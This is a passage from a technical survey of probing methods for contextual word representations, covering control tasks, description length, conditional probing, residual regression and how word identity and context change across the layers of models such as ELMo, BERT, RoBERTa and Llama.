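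where $B_j$ is the $j$th block and $q_{j-1}(y_k)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label $y_k$. A representation from which the probe learns quickly gives a short code. In the alternative, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, so a simple probe gives a shorter code than a complicated one.

On ELMo, a part-of-speech probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate at layer zero and 97.5% accurate at the first contextual layer, while the variational code fell from 163 to 85 kilobits. Voita and Titov call the difference drastic, but the error rate shows a similar change, falling by 60%. Description length is more helpful where accuracy is misleading. At layer zero, the same kind of probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones, but the random tags took 267 kilobits to encode because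 the probe had to memorise them word by word.

Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a randomised encoder that kept ELMo's layer zero. The figures below are online code lengths in kilobits, using the first contextual layer of each network.

| Task | Layer zero | Randomised encoder | Trained ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
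| Dependencies | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relation classification | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

If the randomised encoder's vectors are unique, they have the same mutual information with the labels as the trained ones, but the code lengths clearly differ. How much of the saving required training depends on the task. The randomised encoder achieved 62% of the trained model's saving on part of speech, but only 12% on constituents and 9% on semantic roles. On coreference, its code was longer than layer zero's, so the gap was negative. With the variational code, that gap was slightly positive.

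Under this approach, the gap is how many fewer bits it takes to send a particular set of labels using the contextual vectors instead of the uncontextualised ones, including the bits needed for learning to predict the labels. The gap depends on the size of the dataset, so it is only comparable between representations tested on the same data. Researchers still have to choose a type of probe, but the choice matters less. Across ten probe settings, Voita and Titov found that accuracy at layer zero was sometimes higher for the real tags and sometimes for the random ones, but the real tags always had the shorter code.

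### Learning from a limited number of examples

In 2021 Pimentel revised the original position. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, argue that mutual information leads to odd conclusions about probing because it assumes complete knowledge of the true probabilities. They replace it with the information available to a learner who has seen $N$ labelled examples $d_N$:

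$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N).$$

The first term is the learner's cross-entropy without the vector, and the second is its cross-entropy with the vector. Both use the probabilities the learner assigns but average over what actually occurs.

This "Bayesian mutual information" can be negative when the learner has a mistaken belief. Suppose a learner has to predict a fair coin after seeing another, unrelated coin, and believes that the two match two thirds of the time. Without seeing the other coin, the learner has an average log loss of 1 bit. After seeing it, the learner gives the correct side a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, so the average loss rises to 1.085 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is the difference, −0.085 bits. A probe with little training data can make the same mistake by learning coincidental patterns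 in the vectors.

As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches mutual information if the learner's family of probes includes the true probabilities, and usable information if it doesn't. The 2020 argument therefore applies to the case of unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe. Pimentel and Cotterell now say that in that case there would be no point in using a pretrained model.

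They plotted the measure for training sets ranging from a single example to a full treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. In English part-of-speech tagging, random vectors started far behind fastText and slowly caught up as the training set grew. This fits the theory, because both kinds of vector identify the word and so have the same mutual information with the tag. On English dependency labels, the BERT-type models had negative values when examples were scarce, while fastText had positive ones. With the full English data, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, came out ahead. The number of labelled examples can therefore affect which representation is more informative.

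The gap between two representations is the distance between their curves at a given $N$. The first term of the formula is the same for both, so it cancels and leaves the difference between the two probes' cross-entropies. The same calculation produced the table of eleven languages. The revision changes only what the result measures, as the Turkish figure of −0.13 bits illustrates.

| Approach | What the gap measures | What −0.13 bits means for Turkish |
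|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much the sentence adds to the word in determining the tag | An error, since the true value cannot be negative |
| Usable information | How much better the best probe in the family can do with BERT than with fastText | BERT's vectors suit these probes less well, unless the probes had too little training data |
| Description length | Bits saved in sending the labels, including the cost of learning | No direct reading, because the score leaves out the cost of learning |
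| Bayesian mutual information | How much more a learner gets from BERT than from fastText after $N$ examples | After about 38,000 training words, this learner predicts tags better from fastText |

The last reading requires the fewest assumptions, and it makes the type of probe and the number of training examples part of the result. It doesn't imply that BERT's vectors lack useful context for Turkish. The probe may have struggled to identify the word from BERT's vector, and this may have hurt its performance more than information from the rest of the sentence helped. To separate these two effects, the probe needs both the fastText vector and the BERT vector as input, an approach known as conditional probing.

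## Measuring what the baseline does not already supply

Hewitt and Liang encountered the same ambiguity as in the Turkish result in 2019, when they compared ELMo's two contextual layers. Several groups had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from layer one than from layer two, and Hewitt and Liang's own linear probe scored 97.2% on layer one and 96.6% on layer two. Layer one may represent part of speech better. But it is also closer to the word embeddings, so it may just be easier for a probe to identify the word from its vector and predict that word's usual tag.

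### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how easily a probe can use word identity, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, such as the random tags described earlier. A probe has to memorise these tags word by word, so the highest possible score is the share of test tokens whose words also occurred in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's scores on real and random tags selectivity:

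$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}(\text{real tags}) - \text{Acc}(\text{random tags}).$$

The gap compares two kinds of vector on the same labels, while selectivity compares two sets of labels on the same vectors.

Hewitt and Liang first used selectivity to choose between probes. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. The linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 and scored only 0.1 points lower on the real tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised the larger probe's selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way of regularising a probe, did not help. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe also often mistakenly tagged the word ending in "-s" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "plural"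 and "name" separately and combined them itself, which would make its tags a less faithful reflection of the distinctions in ELMo's representations.

They then compared the two layers and a randomised encoder, using the linear probe throughout.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised encoder | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer one | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
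| ELMo, layer two | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

From layer one to layer two, the probe's accuracy fell by 6 points on the random tags but only 0.6 on the real ones. Word identity is evidently harder to read from layer two, and this alone could explain the lower tagging score. Selectivity also separates layer two from the randomised encoder, although layer two is barely more accurate. But the figures don't settle why layer two scores lower than layer one on tagging, because they don't show how many real tags the probe missed for lack of word identity.

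Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task is too unlike real tagging. In a control task, "love" is either always a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe, which prompts the language model, got 74.5% of random tags right, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The study questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. The representation also contributes, because the probe needs vectors from which it can identify the word, and the comparison between ELMo's layers depends on this.

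Researchers still use control tasks, including for cues other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether transplanting a state will succeed. Transplants from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUC than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

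### Why subtraction can mislead

Subtracting the layer-zero score cannot resolve the puzzle about ELMo, because both layers have the same baseline. If the layers score $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the baseline scores $b$, the difference between their gaps is

$$(s_1 - b) - (s_2 - b) = s_1 - s_2.$$

The baseline cancels out, so layer one stays ahead by the same amount whatever layer zero contains.

Subtraction is most misleading when the baseline and the representation contain different information. For example, a language might have only nouns and verbs. For nine tokens in ten, the word determines the tag, and half of these tokens are nouns and half are verbs. The remaining tokens are ambiguous words like "love", which are equally likely to be nouns or verbs. Before anything is known about a token, its tag has an entropy of 1 bit.

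The baseline vector identifies the word, which determines the tag for nine tokens in ten and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the tenth, an average of 0.1 bits per token. Suppose a contextual representation correctly marks every ambiguous token as a noun or verb but gives all other tokens the same blank vector. It determines the tag for one token in ten and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each of the others, an average of 0.9 bits per token.

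| What the probe receives | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information supplied (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Representation | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0 | 1.0 |

Subtraction gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits, which makes the representation look like a clear failure even though it supplies everything about the tag that the word does not determine. Adding the representation to a probe that already has the baseline reduces the remaining uncertainty from 0.1 bits to zero, an improvement of +0.1 bits.

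A linear probe is enough for this. Suppose the baseline is +1 for words that are always nouns, −1 for words that are always verbs and 0 for ambiguous words. Suppose also that the representation is +1 for ambiguous tokens used as nouns, −1 for ambiguous tokens used as verbs and 0 for all other tokens. The sum of the two numbers is then positive for every noun and negative for every verb.

The two results differ because the gap combines two quantities. For a baseline $B$, a representation $R$ and a tag $T$,

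$$H(T \mid B) - H(T \mid R) = \big[H(T \mid B) - H(T \mid B,R)\big] - \big[H(T \mid R) - H(T \mid B,R)\big].$$

The first bracket is what the representation adds to the baseline, here 0.1 bits, and the second is what the baseline adds to the representation, here 0.9 bits. Subtraction therefore lowers a representation's score by the information that the baseline has and the representation lacks.

The true gain can be negative in this example because the blank vectors violate Pimentel and colleagues' premise that every contextual vector is unique. A real contextual vector nearly always determines its word, but a linear probe may be unable to recover the word from it, which has the same effect on the score.

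### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues proposed measuring the first bracket directly. Their procedure, conditional probing, has three steps:

1. Train a probe on the baseline vector joined to a vector of zeros, $[B; \mathbf{0}]$.
2. Train a probe of the same kind on the baseline joined to the contextual representation, $[B; \phi(X)]$.
3. Subtract the first probe's held-out score from the second's.

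$$\text{conditional gain} = \text{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same size. Since both probes have the baseline, the representation's score does not depend on whether it repeats what the baseline already supplies. With cross-entropy as the score, the result estimates conditional usable information, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$. Hewitt and colleagues proved that it is never negative, essentially because the probe can give the representation a weight of zero. An estimate can still fall slightly below zero if the probe overfits.

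They applied the method to ELMo, using layer zero as the baseline and linear probes for five properties. Universal part of speech uses 17 coarse tags that suit many languages, and the English tags are finer. Sentiment labels apply to whole sentences, so the sentiment probe received the average of the word vectors. All figures are in bits.

| Property | Subtraction, layer one | Subtraction, layer two | Conditioning, layer one | Conditioning, layer two |
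|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| English part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning cut layer one's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02 on universal part of speech, and from 0.04 to 0.01 on the English tags. Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was therefore largely right, because at least half of the lead came from information that layer zero already supplied. The small lead that remained is not explained by word identity, as far as that can be extracted from layer zero with a linear probe.

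The effect was larger in RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers. The following figures for universal part of speech come from the cross-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report for each probe. The last column is the second bracket of the equation above, which is what layer zero adds to a probe that already has the contextual layer.

| RoBERTa layer | Subtraction | Conditioning | What layer zero adds |
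|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.021 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.045 |

The usable information about part of speech falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtracting the baseline, but by only 3% when measured by conditioning on it. The later layers keep nearly all of what context contributed, and most of the apparent loss is in information the word alone would have supplied.

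For dependency labels, conditioning also made the layers more alike, but the effect was smaller. The drop between layers 4 and 12 shrank from 0.119 bits to 0.089. Conditioning made no real difference for named entities and sentiment, because layer zero never added more than about 0.02 bits to what a contextual layer already provided, so subtraction could penalise the layers only slightly. With either method, sentiment information declines towards the last layer, from 0.18 bits at layer 7 to less than 0.1 at layer 12.

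### Reading a conditional gain

A gain of 0.1 bits sounds small, but in the invented language it was all that remained to be learned. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes dividing the conditional gain by the headroom, the difference between what the baseline can predict and what the model's full input can predict. If $R^2_B$ and $R^2_{B,\phi}$ are the probes' scores without and with the representation, and $R^2_{\max}$ is the best score possible from the full input, the normalised gain is

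$$\frac{R^2_{B,\phi} - R^2_B}{R^2_{\max} - R^2_B}.$$

In the invented language, the equivalent ratio in bits is 0.1 / 0.1, or 100%. For RoBERTa, layer zero leaves 0.335 bits of uncertainty about part of speech. If the sentence always determines the tag, layer 4's gain of 0.226 bits is about two thirds of the headroom.

Garg shows that without this step, a representation can wrongly appear to have become much worse. The experiment used small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies of one effect, which requires inferring how much the true effect varies between studies. The probe's target was a measure of the studies' total precision, and the baseline was the sampling error that each study reported. When Garg switched to data dominated by sampling error, the conditional gain in R-squared fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the new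 data contained less information about the variation between studies. The normalised gain stayed at 0.95. In natural language, the best possible score is usually unknown, so researchers have to assume one, and assuming too high a score makes the normalised gain too low.

The baseline does not have to be an embedding. Garg also tested Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which a player's move can flip discs already on the board. The baseline recorded who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. Adding the model's representation to the baseline changed a linear probe's accuracy by −0.001 when the probe labelled each square black, white or empty, but raised it by 0.180 when the labels were "mine", "theirs" or empty. A linear probe can therefore read the effect of the flips from the representation, but only relative to the player whose turn it is. Subtraction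 led to the same conclusions, as expected when the representation has lost little of what the baseline supplies.

A representation can encode a property and still show a conditional gain of zero, because both methods attribute any information it shares with the baseline to the baseline. For example, if the word "hurts" already identifies every sentence about pain, the gain will be zero even if the model also inferred pain from the rest of the sentence.

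The conditional gain also depends on the type of probe. Suppose that each word has a usual tag, noun for half the tokens and verb for the other half, and that one token in ten has the other tag. The representation encodes only whether the token is one of these exceptions. This and the baseline together determine the tag. But a linear probe can only add the two pieces of evidence, and being an exception does not by itself make either tag more likely. Its conditional gain is therefore zero, while a probe with a hidden layer could gain 0.47 bits.

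Conditioning on layer zero also doesn't exclude facts that a later layer looks up from the name alone, such as the latitude of Lyon. To exclude those, researchers would also need to include in the baseline the vector the model produces when its only input is the name.

### Regressing out the static vector

Instead of giving the baseline to the probe, researchers can remove it from the representation and probe the remainder. They fit a linear regression $\hat g$ that predicts every number in the contextual vector from the static vector, and keep the part that the regression fails to predict:

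$$r = \phi(X) - \hat g(B).$$

The remainder $r$ is called the residual. A probe that succeeds on it must be using something other than a linear copy of the static vector. Researchers have also used this method to remove static structure from Llama 2 and Pythia.

For a numerical property and a linear probe, the method is closely related to conditional probing. The residual is uncorrelated with the baseline, so their contributions to R-squared add up:

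$$R^2(B, r) = R^2(B) + R^2(r).$$

A linear probe can do exactly as well with $B$ and $r$ as with $B$ and $\phi(X)$, because it can add the removed part back. The residual's score, $R^2(r)$, therefore equals the conditional gain. This equality assumes unlimited data and a regression without the usual penalty on large weights (regularisation). It fails for probes that need to combine the two inputs in other ways. In the example of usual and unusual tags, a probe with a hidden layer succeeds when it has both the word and the exception marker, but no probe can recover the tag from the marker alone.

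One advantage of the residual is that it is itself a vector, which researchers can use for purposes other than predicting labels.

### Meaning beyond single words in the brain

Neuroscientists use contextual vectors to predict brain activity while people read or listen. Successful predictions are hard to interpret because the vectors reflect both individual words and what the words mean together. For example, "Mary finished the apple" implies that she ate it, although no word in the sentence means "eat". *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition* (Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe, 2022) used regression to isolate this "supra-word meaning".

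They took the vectors from the first contextual layer of ELMo's forward network, which has seen only the preceding text, as a reader would have. For each word in the text, they predicted the preceding word's contextual vector from the layer-zero vectors of 25 consecutive words, ending with the current one:

$$r_{t-1} = h_{t-1} - \hat g(w_{t-24}, \dots, w_t).$$

They then trained linear models to predict brain recordings from either the original vectors or the residuals, and measured how well the predictions correlated with held-out recordings. Nine people had read a chapter of a Harry Potter book during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through its slow effect on blood flow. Eight had read it during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records rapid changes in the magnetic field that neurons produce.

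| Vectors | fMRI | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original contextual vectors | Significant predictions in all eight regions tested | Significant predictions across the whole head |
| Residuals | Significant only in the anterior and posterior temporal lobes | No significant predictions at any sensor or time |

The fMRI result replicated in six people who watched a film. Residuals from GPT-2 also predicted activity in both temporal regions, along with two others. This is reasonable evidence that these areas, including the posterior temporal lobe, carry information beyond a linear combination of the words' own vectors. Some theories had treated the posterior temporal lobe mainly as a site for the meanings of single words. The findings do not show what the additional information is. Toneva and colleagues point out that even if the residual contained a particular kind of meaning, something else in it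 could be responsible for the predictions.

In MEG, the original vectors had succeeded because of information they shared with individual words. Without the regression, that success could have been mistaken for evidence of combined meaning. Toneva and colleagues propose that the brain maintains combined meaning without the synchronised firing that MEG detects, but this explanation is more speculative. The absence of a significant result may be partly due to noise or the small number of participants, and Toneva and colleagues repeated the speech version of the test with only one person.

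Some researchers have removed word-embedding information from the brain recordings instead. *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023) removes features from the model's vectors, on the grounds that brain recordings are noisier, which makes the regression harder to estimate from a limited sample.

### What a linear removal leaves behind

Suppose a static embedding represents three equally common words by the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and a later layer contains the square of this number. The word determines the square, but the square is uncorrelated with the original number, so a linear regression removes only its average. The residual still separates the middle word from the other two, and even a linear probe can detect this difference. Conditional probing with a linear probe has the same weakness, because the probe cannot compute the square from −1, 0 and 1 and therefore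 performs better when the later layer supplies it.

Toneva and colleagues acknowledge that some dimensions of ELMo's contextual vectors may be nonlinear functions of a single word, which their regression would not fully remove. Part of what they call supra-word meaning could therefore be single-word meaning in another form. To test this, one could run each word through the network by itself and add the resulting vectors to the regression.

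Regressing on word identity removes more than regressing on the static vector. With one-hot vectors as input, the regression amounts to subtracting each word's average contextual vector. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average vector. The "if" direction has a short proof. For a linear classifier with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing each vector with its class average cannot increase the average loss. If all the averages are equal, the replaced vectors are identical, and the classifier can only make a constant guess. After the subtraction, every word's average is zero, so a linear probe can no longer identify the word.

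A nonlinear probe may still be able to identify the word from the residuals. Suppose the residuals of one word are always −1 or 1 and those of another are always −3 or 3. Both sets can average zero, but the size of a residual still reveals the word. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE has removed the linear difference between them.

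In practice, a regression can remove too little or too much, as Huo and Dunbar (2026) note in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* They wanted to know whether speech models represent words or only the sounds that make them up, so they regressed out the phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language. In the ninth layer of HuBERT, a speech model, a linear probe's accuracy on phonemes fell from 86% to 28%, still well above the 11.6% expected from always guessing the most common phoneme. They had deliberately left in much of the remaining phoneme information by fitting the regression without sounds that form a whole word by themselves, to avoid removing information about words. When they included those sounds, phoneme accuracy fell below 16% in the first ten layers.

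Which error matters more depends on the claim. Huo and Dunbar wanted to show that word information survives, so removing too much would only have made their test stricter. Removing too much is the greater risk for a negative result, such as Toneva and colleagues' in MEG, because the regression also removes any contextual information that varies linearly with the words.

Newer methods also aim to remove nonlinear traces. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tests one that projects GloVe vectors onto fewer dimensions to remove gender information. Keeping fewer dimensions makes gender harder for a nonlinear probe to recover. Removing word identity this thoroughly could also discard the contextual information that researchers want to measure.

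## How word identity and context change from layer to layer

To find where a property emerges in a model, researchers plot a probe's score at every layer, starting from layer zero. The gap at each layer is the curve's height above its starting point, so anything that distorts a single gap can also distort the curve's shape. In RoBERTa, for example, the apparent loss of part-of-speech information in the later layers was mostly a loss of word identity.

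### What a depth curve mixes

A curve can rise because the layers have added information from context, or fall because the probe can no longer identify the word as easily. It can also rise or fall because a layer has rearranged its vectors in a way that makes the same information easier or harder for the probe to use.

Suppose that a probe has to label tokens as nouns or verbs. For 80% of tokens the word settles the answer, and for the other 20% only the context does. At a given layer, the probe can identify the word for a share $r$ of the unambiguous tokens, can read the relevant context for a share $c$ of the ambiguous ones, and guesses the rest with even odds. Its accuracy is

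$$0.8\left(r + \tfrac{1-r}{2}\right) + 0.2\left(c + \tfrac{1-c}{2}\right) = 0.5 + 0.4r + 0.1c.$$

| Layer | Word identity readable ($r$) | Context readable ($c$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 92% |

The curve peaks at layer 4, although the contextual information keeps growing until layer 10. Both shares also depend on the probe. A probe with a hidden layer might still identify 100% of the words at layer 10, which would move the peak even though the model is the same.

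A rising curve is ambiguous too, unless a second curve for the same words run alone rules out look-ups like the latitude of Lyon.

### How quickly BERT adds context

"Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, used 34 such semantic classes to measure how well each layer of BERT represents a word's meaning in its sentence. They took up to 100 Wikipedia contexts for each combination of word and class, 5.4 million in all, and trained a probe with one hidden layer for each class. A combination counted as correct if the probe classified at least half of its contexts correctly, so frequent words did not dominate the score.

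Because the sentence matters for these labels, Zhao and colleagues used pooled baselines, which average the uncontextualised vectors of all the words in the sentence.

| Vectors | F1 |
|---|---|
| Pooled random vectors | 0.630 |
| Pooled layer zero of BERT | 0.670 |
| Pooled fastText | 0.707 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.645 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.688 |
| BERT, layer 3 | 0.708 |
| BERT, layer 5 | 0.766 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 0.810 |
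| BERT, layer 10 | 0.828 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.831 |

The paper numbers the transformer layers from 0, so its "layer 0" is layer 1 here. The largest increase between adjacent layers, 4.3 points, is from layer 1 to layer 2, and half of the total rise is complete by layer 4. Zhao and colleagues conclude that context has its strongest effects in the lower layers and that the top two layers add very little.

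The early jump is less impressive when compared with the pooled baselines. Layer 1 scores below an average of the layer-zero vectors and only 1.5 points above an average of random vectors, which reflects only which words are in the sentence. Part of the jump therefore brings BERT up to the level of a bag of words. BERT is clearly ahead of all three pooled baselines only from layer 4 onward, and by layer 12 it leads the best of them by 12 points.

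The true layer zero scored 0.652, close to GloVe (0.680) and fastText (0.626) and far above random vectors (0.267). That test gave the probe one vector per word and asked for all the word's classes at once, so the gap between 0.652 and the contextual scores is not meaningful. Zhao and colleagues provide a better reference with an experiment that limited how much of the sentence BERT could see. When BERT saw only the target word, all its layers performed similarly and badly. Processing the word alone therefore explains little of the rise, although one-word texts are unusual input for BERT. Most of the improvement came from adding the nearest two to four words on either side.

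Zhao and colleagues also averaged each word's vectors over all its contexts. These averages scored 0.744 at layer 1 and about 0.81 in the last four layers, and the researchers suggested that BERT's performance may come more from its powerful learning than from context. However, skip-gram vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text reached 0.787, which weakens this argument because a much simpler system that learned from the same contexts achieved most of the improvement over layer zero.

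A probe's score can depend heavily on the form in which information is encoded. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging, the score of their existing probes on its last layer fell from 0.835 to 0.072. New probes trained on the same vectors reached 0.735, so most of the information about semantic classes was still there, but in a different form.

### How much of a vector is the word

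A word's vector can change a great deal with context while a probe can still easily identify the word from it, so a probe's score is a poor measure of how contextual the vector is. Ethayarajh instead compared a word's vectors across sentences. In an article for the Stanford AI Lab, he asks whether BERT has one representation of "mouse" for the rodent and another for the device, or a different one for every context. He found that a word's vectors became less alike in higher layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Words such as "the" and "of", which have few meanings but occur in many contexts, had the least similar vectors. This suggests that the models do not simply choose from a short list of senses.

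Ethayarajh then asked how well a single static vector could replace all of a word's contextual ones. For each word, he stacked its vectors at a given layer into a matrix and computed the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how much the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. The "maximum explainable variance" is

$$\text{MEV} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

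The ratio would be 1 if all the vectors pointed the same way. It has to be corrected because the vectors of all words point in roughly similar directions in the higher layers. In GPT-2's last layer, two random words have a cosine similarity of almost 1. Ethayarajh therefore computed the same ratio for a random mixture of words and subtracted it. The corrected ratio averaged below 5% in every layer of all three models.

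This does not mean that context makes up 95% of a vector. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, use an identity that separates the two parts. For the vectors of one word,

$$Q = M + V,$$

where $Q$ is their average squared length, $M$ is the squared length of their average, and $V$ is their variance around that average. At layer 6 of BERT, the values were as follows.

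| Word | $Q$ | $M$ | $V$ | Share of $Q$ from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "winked" | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 | 83% |
| "once" | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 | 49% |

By this measure, one fixed vector accounts for about half of "once" and most of "winked". Taken literally, Ethayarajh's formula could not give a lower share, because the best single direction captures at least as much as the direction of the average. But his values for BERT were below 5% even before the correction, so they appear to describe only the variation around a word's average, which is what "variance" normally means.

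On this reading, the result is compatible with strong static baselines. A probe that sorts thousands of words into categories can rely on differences between the words' average representations, which a measure of variation within one word leaves out.

A probe can identify a word even when word identity accounts for only a small share of the total variance. For example, suppose two equally common words have vectors of 100 numbers. The first number is always 1 for one word and −1 for the other, and the other 99 vary with context, each with a variance of 1. Word identity accounts for only 1% of the variance, but a linear probe can identify the word every time from the first number.

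Ethayarajh's static vectors support this explanation. He took the first principal component of each word's contextual vectors as a static embedding. The embeddings from BERT's first layer beat both GloVe and fastText on six of nine benchmarks, but those from higher layers were weaker. On SimLex-999, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.315 at layer 1 to 0.233 at layer 12. Similarly, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that in the deeper layers of six models, the variance between words' average vectors shrinks relative to the variance among each word's vectors.

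### Same word or same meaning

Meaning does not necessarily take over as the word's share declines. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared word identity and meaning in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They studied superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A neuron that is active for both the "lender" and "riverside" senses of "bank" may simply respond to the word, though it can look like evidence of superposition.

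They selected 407 words with at least two distinct meanings from a corpus in which people had labelled the senses. They then measured how similar the neurons' activity was for four kinds of sentence pair: same word and same meaning ($S$), same word with a different meaning ($P$), synonyms ($Y$), and unrelated words ($U$). The lexical contribution ratio is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{P - Y}{S - U}.$$

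The ratio is positive when sharing a word makes activity more similar than sharing a meaning does, and equals 1 when the word accounts for all of the similarity. As a baseline, Ait Hou and Hwa computed the same ratio from the token embeddings.

| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | About a quarter of the way up | Just past the middle | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
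| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The ratio stays above zero at every layer tested. It ends well below its starting point in all five models, but in ELECTRA and the two largest models it rises again partway through the layers. In Llama 2 it nearly doubles between the layer a quarter of the way up and the middle layer.

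If the two sentences use the same form of a word, its two occurrences have identical embeddings in the uncontextualised baseline, whatever they mean, so $S$ and $P$ are both 1 and the ratio becomes $(1-Y)/(1-U)$. This is below 1 only because synonyms have more similar embeddings than unrelated words do. In the left-to-right models, the first layer exceeds the baseline, which Ait Hou and Hwa interpret as the model amplifying word identity. But the excess is only 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.10 in Llama 2, and all the later values they report are below the baseline. Most of the effect could therefore come from the embeddings, with the layers gradually reducing it.

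Similarity measured across all neurons can miss information that is easy to recover with a probe. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons distinguished strongly between a word's two senses. Probes on these neurons identified the sense with 91% accuracy, compared with 42% for probes on neurons that barely distinguished the senses. The 91% is partly a result of selection, because Ait Hou and Hwa chose the neurons for how well they separated the senses. Probes on both groups of neurons identified the word form about 85% of the time.

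### Whether the word stays readable

A more direct test is to train a probe at every layer to name the input token. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, did this for versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and for two models designed to produce text embeddings. At each layer, the probe applies a linear map to the token's vector $h_\ell$ and compares the result with every row $e_v$ of the model's embedding table:

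$$\text{score}(v) = \cos(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell,\; e_v).$$

The map starts as the identity, so before training the probe finds the nearest input embedding. The probe succeeds if a linear map can bring the vector back close to its layer-zero position.

Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. The token is therefore harder to recover with this probe in the middle layers, but those layers may still retain it. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the vectors of a left-to-right model still determine the text. The probe may also have had too little data, since Rizwan and colleagues typically used up to 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens to train a matrix with millions of entries.

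They also tested whether shared words mislead comparisons of meaning. One item consists of "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and a copy of the first sentence with "inside" changed to "outside". A layer passes if the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. Failures occurred throughout the models, even in those trained specifically to compare meanings, and were most common around the middle layers. Shared wording was therefore most misleading in the layers where the probe was least accurate at identifying the token. This can happen because two sentences with nearly the same tokens can have similar vectors even if no linear probe can recover the exact tokens.

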